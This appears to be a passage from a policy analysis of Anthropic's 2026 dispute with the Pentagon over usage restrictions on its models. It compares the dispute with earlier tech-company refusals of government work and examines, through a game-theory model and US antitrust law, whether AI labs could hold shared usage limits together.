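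Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that its positions on AI regulation and safety could hurt its business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc. It might face investigations, or enforcement that similar rivals would not face. The filing does not name Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios calling the subtext "clear".

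In the passage on criticism from politicians, Anthropic listed its public positions, stated values, policy advocacy and executives' statements as causes. The two restrictions could count as stated values, but most of the list is lobbying and public statements. Such warnings are broad by design, so the list is weak evidence about which cause matters most. The passage does show that Anthropic expected the trouble to continue even if it won its lawsuits.

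The prospectus also mentions an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the risk that export controls return, and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. None of these is necessarily political. A company that grew as fast as Anthropic would attract regulators under any president. Evidence that officials had singled it out would have to include a rival that did much the same thing without facing the same treatment. Anthropic said that it had supported political groups and would continue to do so.

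### Agencies that kept dealing with Anthropic

The US government kept working with Anthropic after Trump ordered agencies to drop its products. US officials and the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Commerce first relaxed its June order for people who defend computer networks, which suggests that the government valued Mythos for that work.

Even the National Security Agency was starting to deploy Mythos in the spring, according to news reports, although it belongs to the department that had just excluded Anthropic. But this kind of access comes from what the models can do. An agency that protects computer networks wants the best tool for finding flaws, whether or not it likes the supplier, and it can use that tool without listening to the company about surveillance law or chip exports. The evidence that Anthropic can still change the administration's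 mind on policy is much weaker. The best example is that the administration lifted the June controls after two weeks of talks, but those controls were about Anthropic's own product.

The administration has moved some way toward Anthropic's view that governments should check powerful models before release. The prospectus cites a White House framework that covers AI models before deployment. Such a framework would have been surprising in early 2025, when Trump's officials were undoing Biden's rules. The models themselves probably did more to cause this change than Anthropic's lobbying did. By September, AI agents had hacked outside companies, and concern about AI safety had spread to both parties.

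### Supporters outside the administration

Members of both parties criticised the Pentagon's designation in March, which shows that Anthropic still had support in Congress. The designation remains in place, however, and some of the critics objected to how the government had behaved but had no strong view on the two restrictions.

On April 3, five weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic registered a political action committee called AnthroPAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees can voluntarily give it up to $5,000 each a year, and it donates to candidates of both parties. Many large companies have such committees. Even if 1,000 employees gave the maximum, AnthroPAC would raise $5 million a year, so it is better suited to getting meetings with lawmakers than to deciding elections.

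Anthropic also found support in its home state of California. Governor Gavin Newsom's office promoted a partnership that offers state agencies and local governments a 50% discount on Claude, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. California could be a useful customer, and Anthropic had already backed the state's AI safety law. But closer ties with a leading Democrat give Trump's allies another reason to call the company partisan.

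Foreign leaders did not avoid Amodei either. A photograph published with Nguyen (2026), *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable*, shows him at a working lunch on AI with the G7 leaders at their summit in France on June 17, five days after the export order. Other technology executives also attended, so the invitation reflects the importance of AI companies more than sympathy with Anthropic. Foreign governments also had a new reason for caution, because the order had cut off their citizens' access to Anthropic's best models overnight.

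### How much of the political cost came from the refusal

The refusal mostly explains why Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and why Trump issued his order to civilian agencies. Anthropic had quarrelled with the White House for months without losing a major contract, and Hegseth offered to drop his threats if the company accepted his terms. The courts disagree about whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to Anthropic's public criticism, but the company would not have made that criticism if it had signed.

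The earlier hostility probably made the response harsher. OpenAI, which had not spent the previous year fighting the administration over state laws and chips, got a written limit on surveillance within days of the ban on Anthropic. A company with better relations might have won a similar compromise, or lost its contract without being called a threat to national security.

Present evidence does not justify attributing the June export order to the two restrictions. This affects the estimate of the total harm they did to Anthropic, because the order affected every customer of its best models, while the Pentagon's exclusion affects a small part of its business. The September campaign seems partly attributable to the restrictions, since Amodei's opponents had disliked him for years but the fight with Hegseth made him better known.

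A lab with the same two restrictions and no record of opposing the president would probably have lost less political influence. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms but continued its lobbying, it would probably have kept its military contracts and still had enemies in the White House.

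## What happened to other technology companies that refused government work?

The government's treatment of Anthropic was unusual. In five earlier disputes, officials mostly complained and then got what they wanted from someone else. Only a former chief executive who was fighting a criminal conviction claimed that officials had retaliated by withholding other business.

| What the company refused | Who else supplied it | What officials did | Known financial effect | Did the company reverse? |
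|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: renewing its contract for Project Maven | Palantir and others | Criticised Google in public | Lost a $9 million contract that it expected to grow to $250 million a year | Yes, fully by 2026 |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020: facial recognition for police | Clearview AI, NEC and others | Trump reposted a call to bar Microsoft from federal contracts | Apparently very small | IBM partly; Amazon made its pause indefinite |
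| Apple, 2016: software to help unlock an iPhone | An outside contractor | Obtained a court order, then dropped the case | None visible | No, it refused again in 2020 |
| Microsoft, 2025: some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit | Amazon, according to the unit's reported plan | No known penalty | Not published; a smaller contract is likely | No |
| Qwest, 2001: a secret National Security Agency request | AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, according to a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive | Allegedly withheld a contract | $200 million, if the claim is true | Reportedly cooperated during the 2002 Olympics |

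### Google's withdrawal from Maven

Google was easy to replace in 2018. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff in June that the company would let its Maven contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The project was still young, and the Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers. Palantir eventually became the main one.

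The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, although the company expected it to bring in $250 million a year. Even $250 million was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. Google probably lost more by giving up its position, since Palantir's Maven-related contracts could now be worth more than $1 billion. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles.

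Trump complained in March 2019 that Google was helping China's military but not America's. He met Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, later that month and said Pichai was committed to the US military. No agency excluded Google, and by 2022 it had a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. Staff protested again, but this time management told them that Google "proudly" works with the military, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). About 600 employees had signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, compared with thousands in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining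 power. The 2018 refusal had depended heavily on staff pressure, so it was vulnerable once that bargaining power weakened.

### The limits on police facial recognition

Three companies restricted facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it.

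The three companies gave up very little money. Microsoft said it was already not selling facial recognition to US police departments. The best-known police customer for Amazon's Rekognition, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches in 2019. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, so the decisions limited the three companies' own involvement more than they limited police use of the technology.

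Richard Grenell, who had recently been Trump's acting director of national intelligence, wrote that Microsoft should lose its federal contracts, and Trump reposted the message. Microsoft kept its contracts, and three months later the Pentagon reaffirmed its choice of the company for the $10 billion cloud contract that Google had declined to pursue.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. IBM partly reversed its position in 2023, when it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included facial recognition. IBM argued that the contract was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not a general-purpose product. The wording of the promise makes that argument defensible, but people who heard the promise in 2020 probably did not expect IBM to build face matching for a government.

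### Apple's fight over a locked phone

The FBI could not replace Apple so easily. In February 2016 a judge ordered the company to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone without the phone erasing its data. It was the work phone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. His employer, the county, owned the phone and had agreed to the search. Apple had already handed over data from the phone's online backups, but it refused to write the software because the same tool could unlock other phones.

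Unlike in the other cases, the government was trying to use a law from 1789 to compel Apple to do something, rather than buy something from it. This makes the case more like Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act than like the designation. The Justice Department accused Apple of protecting its brand, and Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. But the government made its demand in court, where Apple could contest it before doing anything.

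The case ended in March, when the FBI paid a contractor to get into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all its outside contractors for help before it went to court. Officials had treated Apple as the only possible supplier without properly checking for others.

Apple's revenue fell that year, but the company had forecast a fall in iPhone sales weeks before the court order, so there is little reason to blame the refusal. In January 2020, after a shooting at a naval base in Florida, Trump complained that Apple would not unlock "phones used by killers" even though his government was helping the company on trade. Apple still refused, and the government did not sanction it.

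### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft switched off services that a military customer was using, which is the closest match for what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its investigators examined billing records, emails and other internal documents, but not the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the story. On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see.

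Microsoft's refusal probably did not stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to extracts from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defense ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. In May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to go further and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses.

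The commercial damage seems real but is hard to separate from Microsoft's earlier losses. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* cites estimates that Israeli defense units moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in the months before May 2026. The ministry was due to renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. But Amazon and Google had won Israel's main government cloud tender in 2021, and agencies were already moving to them. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) lists both that defeat and the dispute over Unit 8200 among the reasons for Microsoft's weak position in the country.

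Refusing may also have reduced Microsoft's legal risk. Some of the data was on servers in Europe, where privacy law is strict, and the company reportedly worried about its exposure there.

Globes also reports that Amazon and Google are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel Israeli contracts unilaterally. Customers can therefore reduce the risk of losing a service by choosing a supplier that accepts such terms. Trump sought similar protection for US national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum.

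### Qwest's claim of retaliation

Qwest was a large American telephone company. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, says that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked it on February 27, 2001 to join a secret program that Qwest's top lawyer considered illegal. The details are blacked out in the court papers. Nacchio's lawyer said that the NSA had asked for customers' phone records without a warrant, and that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth complied, according to CBS News.

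Nacchio alleges that the government then withdrew a separate contract worth $200 million, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. Qwest had hoped to work on Groundbreaker, a project to modernise the NSA's computer systems, but the agency gave the main contract to other companies in July 2001. If Nacchio is right, this is the closest precedent for Anthropic, because officials would have punished Qwest for refusing one piece of business by withholding another.

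Nacchio had a strong reason to make the claim, because prosecutors had charged him with selling shares while he knew that Qwest was in trouble, and he wanted to show that he had expected valuable secret contracts. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Sentenced to 72 Months* (2007). The judge considered the NSA's request irrelevant to the charges. Nacchio could not present what ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* calls his "classified defense", so the jury never evaluated it.

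The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's account "a lie". In a filing, prosecutors pointed out that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group that won Groundbreaker. This makes a complete blacklisting unlikely, but Qwest could still have lost a bigger role. *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), from the national security blog emptywheel, concluded that the filings did not settle why Qwest lost the work. In their filing, prosecutors did not dispute that the NSA had made a request that Qwest thought illegal.

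The other main witness, Qwest's government liaison James Payne, was inconsistent. In July 2006 he said the February meeting was not about big contracts. In October he said it was about Groundbreaker, and an email he wrote at the time supports this, according to emptywheel's *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*. That confirms the subject of the meeting but not the alleged motive for withholding the contract.

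Qwest may not have refused for long. emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* (2013) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Qwest let the FBI and NSA use interception equipment around Salt Lake City for the 2002 Winter Olympics. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general describes an unnamed "Company E" whose chief executive agreed in February 2002 to help with security for the same event. emptywheel presumes that Company E was Qwest, in which case the chief executive was Nacchio.

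The claim is therefore possible but unproven, and should count only as a warning that this kind of retaliation can happen in secret.

### What makes punishment more likely

Officials have little reason to fight a supplier they can easily replace, though that supplier will probably lose the sale. Google in 2018 and the facial recognition companies were in this position. Officials pushed hardest against Apple and Anthropic, which they thought they couldn't replace. The FBI dropped its case against Apple once it found another way into the phone, but the Pentagon kept Anthropic excluded even after replacing Claude. The lack of a substitute is therefore a better explanation for the pressure on both companies than for Anthropic's later punishment.

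Restrictions also matter more when the customer already uses the product. Google declined to renew a contract, and the 2020 limits mostly affected future sales, so few officials had to rebuild anything quickly. Anthropic's restrictions applied to a model that the military used every day. But Microsoft cut off services in use and kept the customer, which still wanted its other products, so restricting a product already in use does not by itself lead to punishment.

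Refusing publicly seems to matter less than the Anthropic dispute suggests. Apple, Google and the three facial recognition companies all did so, and officials sanctioned none of them. Qwest, which refused in secret, is the only company in the table whose former chief executive alleges retaliation. Public statements probably angered Hegseth and Michael, but other officials heard similar criticism and took no formal action.

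Threatening to cancel a contract is less effective against a company that earns little from the government, because it can afford the loss. Google, Apple and Anthropic were all in this position. An official who wants to force such a company to back down has to threaten its other business, as Hegseth did. A small defense contractor is much more vulnerable because losing its contract may ruin it.

How much a government depends on the company also matters. The US government relies on Microsoft's software, so barring Microsoft from federal contracts in 2020 would have caused chaos in Trump's agencies. Israel's defense ministry still needed Windows and Office after the dispute over Unit 8200. Anthropic, by contrast, had only one family of products to withhold, and rivals sold similar ones.

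The biggest difference is probably officials' willingness to retaliate. Trump attacked Apple, Google and Microsoft during his first term, but his administration did not turn those attacks into orders. In 2026, it turned his attack on Anthropic into orders within hours. His second administration may be more willing to punish companies, though the earlier targets were also much larger and more useful to the administration than Anthropic. The same officials did not punish Google when it withdrew from a Pentagon drone competition in February 2026.

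### The refusals that stay secret

Five cases cannot show how often governments punish refusals. Even if officials punished 30% of refusals, five cases chosen at random would include no punishment about one time in six. These cases are also far from random, because they involve famous companies and disputes that reached the press. They differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one condition, and one of them concerns a foreign government.

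The NSA draft, which became public only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, describes the agency's approaches to seven unnamed companies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Companies A, B and C agreed to help within days, and Company D gave minimal support. Company E's chief executive agreed, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F stayed out because it worried about legal liability. The NSA gave up on Company G when its lawyer wanted an outside opinion, because the agency thought the company's help wasn't worth the risk of telling more people.

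The draft describes participation as voluntary and mentions no penalty for the companies that stayed out. An agency's own report might well omit a penalty, but if the account is right, several companies refused quietly and suffered no harm. Ignoring such cases makes refusal look riskier than it is.

Quiet concessions can make companies look more resistant than they were. In 2003 Company C, worried about liability, asked for a written legal opinion. The attorney general sent a letter directing it to comply, and it kept cooperating. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to let users fully encrypt their online backups after the FBI objected, though Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple, the company best known for refusing the FBI, may therefore have given way on a feature that affected far more people than its refusal to unlock one phone did. It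 introduced such encryption in 2022.

Companies that expect severe punishment are the most likely to give in before a dispute becomes public, so the known refusals come disproportionately from companies that thought they could survive the consequences. Their experience is therefore a poor guide for a small lab with one large government customer.

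## When does refusing alone fail, and could labs hold the same limits together?

A lab that refuses alone usually loses the sale to a rival, and the use it objected to can go ahead anyway. If every capable supplier refused, the government would have to accept the limit or do without their models. A joint refusal is hard to arrange, because each lab gains by selling while the others refuse, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

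### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs dislike some lawful use of AI, such as mass surveillance, and a government offers a contract that would allow it. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the logic.

The contract is worth 10. If both labs accept, they split it. If only one accepts, it gets the whole contract, and the other gains goodwill, G, from customers and staff but suffers a punishment, P. If both refuse, the government gives in and accepts the limit. The labs split the contract, and each gains another 3 because the use it opposes does not happen.

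| Payoff to a lab that... | if its rival accepts | if its rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | 5 | 10 |
| refuses | G − P | 8 |

If G = 2 and P = 4, refusing alone yields −2. A lab that expects its rival to accept can get 5 by accepting or −2 by refusing. If it expects its rival to refuse, it can get 10 by accepting or 8 by refusing. Accepting is better either way, so the labs face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accept and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both refused.

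Even with no punishment (P = 0), refusing alone yields 2, which is less than the 5 from signing. Refusing alone is better than signing only if goodwill minus punishment exceeds half the value of the contract, so a lab that defeats the punishment in court may still be worse off than if it had signed.

With P = 0 and G = 6, refusing alone yields 6, so a lab whose rival accepts would rather refuse. But the rival still prefers accepting, which yields 10, to joining the refusal, which yields 8. The stable result is that one lab refuses and the other accepts. The first lab keeps its limits as a way to distinguish itself in the market, and the government gets the use it wanted from the second.

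In 2026 one lab refused and its rivals accepted, which looks like this last case. But Anthropic refused under threat of a heavy punishment, and the goodwill it earned was probably worth little money. It may have expected the courts to undo the punishment. It may also care about keeping its own product out of a use it thinks is wrong, even if a rival's product is used instead. With the first set of numbers, a lab would refuse alone only if it valued keeping its product out at more than 7.

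### What the game leaves out

Labs that refuse together can still lose the contract if another lab accepts whatever the government asks. xAI had a deal for classified use by February 23, so a pact that week between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have left out a willing supplier. The pact might still have given them some leverage, because officials admitted at the time that rivals were behind Claude in specialised government work. By the autumn the Pentagon had more suppliers and better substitutes, so a pact would have had to include more companies.

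The government can also use a model without asking anyone's permission. Meta's licence lets US defense agencies run its open-weight Llama models on their own computers, and an agency could train a smaller model for a narrow task such as matching records. These models may be worse than a leading lab's, but having them as alternatives limits what the government would give up for access to a leading lab's model.

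The game also assumes that the government gives in when both labs refuse, but it might punish both. And the labs had more than two choices, since OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and still got some written limits.

### What could make a joint refusal hold

In the game, accepting alone yields only 2 more than refusing together, and fairly small changes can close that gap. If each lab valued preventing the use at 6 instead of 3, refusing together would yield 11, and neither would gain by accepting alone. A penalty of more than 2 for breaking a promise to refuse would also work.

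Labs can also hold the same limits more easily when they face the same choice every year. Suppose each lab permanently stops refusing once the other has accepted. A lab that breaks ranks gains 2 this year and loses 3 in every later year, so it ends up worse off unless it values next year's result at less than 40% of this year's. But the threat works only if each lab can see what the other has signed. The Pentagon's contracts are mostly secret, and even a senator could not get the full terms.

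*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) identifies five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. The paper is about responsible development in general, but each factor corresponds to something in the game.

| Factor | Meaning in the game | In the 2026 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab is confident that the other will refuse | Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" |
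| Shared upside | Refusing together pays well | Untested, because the labs never refused together |
| Low exposure | Refusing alone costs little | Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors |
| Low advantage | Accepting alone gains little | Rivals took Anthropic's place on the classified networks |
| Shared downside | Both labs suffer if both accept | The labs got contracts, and most of the risk falls on other people |

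The last row is probably the hardest to change. If all the labs cut corners on safety and cause an accident, they may all suffer for it, but if they all allow surveillance, the people under surveillance bear most of the harm. Labs therefore have less self-interest in cooperating on usage limits than on preventing accidents.

A summary by de Neufville (2022) in the *State of AI Ethics Report* groups solutions to such problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community. Amodei relies heavily on the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

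If Amodei is right, refusing earns a lab goodwill and also makes accepting more damaging for its rival. A joint refusal needs that second effect. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures, but something like it happened to OpenAI. Its Pentagon deal led to customer boycotts, and its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated parts of it.

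The pressure faded quickly, though. Nolan reported that Google's deal two months later appeared to have weaker terms but drew less scrutiny, even from Google's own staff. The first company to accept seems to take most of the criticism, which makes it easier for the next to accept.

### The employees who asked their companies to stand together

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter asking the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Its organisers did not work for either company, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of February 26. *Google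 and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10. That was fewer than one in 200 of the two companies' employees, although AI researchers are harder to replace than most staff. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

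The joint letter argued that Pentagon officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

Whether that is right depends on how much the labs care about preventing the use. In the original game, a lab that knows its rival will refuse still does better by accepting, because it then collects 10. The letter's argument works if each lab values preventing the use at 6. Each would then refuse if it were sure the other would too, but with G = 2 and P = 4 it would have to be more than 87.5% sure. Without the punishment, that threshold would be 75%. Punishing one lab therefore makes a joint refusal harder even among labs that want it.

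The companies' behaviour fits the original game better. On February 27 Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Altman's statement had some substance, because OpenAI kept part of Anthropic's position on surveillance, but OpenAI did not wait to see whether the companies could get more by holding out together.

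Google signed in April, despite a new protest letter that eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. By then, as Nolan notes, Google could argue that it was hardly the only company to accept such terms and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Both arguments had become stronger since February, because OpenAI had signed and the government had punished Anthropic.

A larger letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies and concerned the speed of AI development rather than military use. It described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Asking the government for help makes sense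 when the problem is a race between companies, but is much less promising when the government is the customer that wants the limits removed.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that adopts a limit on its own has made no agreement, so it is fairly safe even if its rivals independently do the same. The legal risk begins when one lab promises to refuse on condition that another does.

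Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal agreement to pause AI development could be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they supply.

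A shared usage limit looks less dangerous in one way, because the labs would keep developing models and competing on price and quality, and would withhold only a few uses. But they would also be refusing as a group to serve a customer unless it accepted their terms, which resembles the boycott that the Supreme Court held illegal per se in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990). In that case, lawyers who defended poor clients at public expense in Washington, D.C., had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. Labs could reply that they were not asking for more money, but a court might still see the shared limit as an agreement not to undercut one another.

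Good intentions might not protect the labs under the rule of reason either. Felstead cites National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs that wanted to protect Americans' privacy would face the same difficulty, because privacy from the government does not benefit competition.

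Felstead also discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing work on models that fail safety tests. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when a pause begins. He finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between labs, though it still works much like one. Labs could do the same for usage limits by having one auditor check their government contracts, but the legal risks would be similar.

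Features that make a pact effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. In the game, labs need a penalty of more than 2 to keep each other to the pact, and a written penalty would be the best evidence against them. Even labs that expected to win might not want years of lawsuits, with triple damages if they lost. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good.

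### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

The best recent evidence comes from a dispute about how fast companies should develop AI, so it applies to usage limits only by analogy. On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposal the same day.

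Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the exchange was an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

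These are allegations, and public support for a proposal falls short of a binding commitment. But the suit shows that companies can be sued over less than that. If the chief executives of three labs announced on the same day that they would refuse mass surveillance, a plaintiff could make much the same argument. The plaintiff could also easily find witnesses among the Pentagon's other suppliers to testify about what the labs had withheld.

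Amodei had anticipated this problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, rejected the idea, saying there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. The administration later described the companies' bid as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

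Critics outside the administration were also suspicious of the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) treat it as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By contrast, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked in May for clear "safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another objected to letting agencies weigh harm to competition against unrelated benefits,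 partly because of the engineers' case. That objection would apply at least as strongly to usage limits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies are rewriting their rules on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, which gives them a chance to provide guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that labs can already do more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

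Neither guidance nor a waiver is likely to help labs that want to restrain the Pentagon. The Justice Department would have to approve an agreement aimed at another part of the same government, and that government has called one lab's refusal a threat to national security. The administration does accept some joint promises. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Those promises cover how companies run themselves and do not restrict the government's use of what it buys.

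### A pact would be a stronger veto

Even a lawful pact would weaken one of Anthropic's best arguments, that it had no veto over the military because the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. If all the leading labs refused together, the Pentagon would lose that alternative, and a handful of executives could stop an elected government from using AI in a lawful way. People who accept one company's right to refuse might reasonably object to an entire industry refusing together.

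The objection is weaker if the labs coordinate less. A standards body could define "fully autonomous" or set a reliability test for weapons, and leave each lab to decide whether to sell. Each lab could also choose to publish the limits in its government contracts, which would let staff and customers see which labs had given way. These steps carry less legal risk than a pact, but a lab could still accept the Pentagon's terms at any time.

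Labs can also lobby together for a law. Even the subscribers who sued in September said they did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding legal requirement are plainly not conspiring, and a law could cover suppliers that would never join a pact.

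## Which laws could make restraint affordable?

A law limiting what the government may do would most help a lab that refuses certain uses of its models, because rivals could not win contracts by agreeing to uses that were illegal for the government. Senators have introduced several such bills since February 2026. The bill closest to becoming law covers weapons but would still allow fully autonomous ones. Other laws could protect a lab from punishment or bring it customers elsewhere, but rivals could still take the work it refused.

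### Turning the Pentagon's weapons policy into law

A law on autonomous weapons would probably build on Directive 3000.09, which already has a review process. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from a slightly different three before troops use it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the officials who approve development. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

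The directive does not ban any weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters when the department revised it that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also looser than it sounds. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that a person can meet it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

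Congress has so far mostly imposed reporting requirements. Under recent defense laws, the Pentagon must brief lawmakers within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves, and give notice of any waiver. The Pentagon can still weaken the policy, but these requirements make it harder to do so quietly. Trump's deadline for an updated directive passed in early September with no public sign of a new version.

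The Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 would go further. Congress nearly always passes this annual law, which sets defense policy. The draft's AI section largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, and it includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted that section into the draft. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

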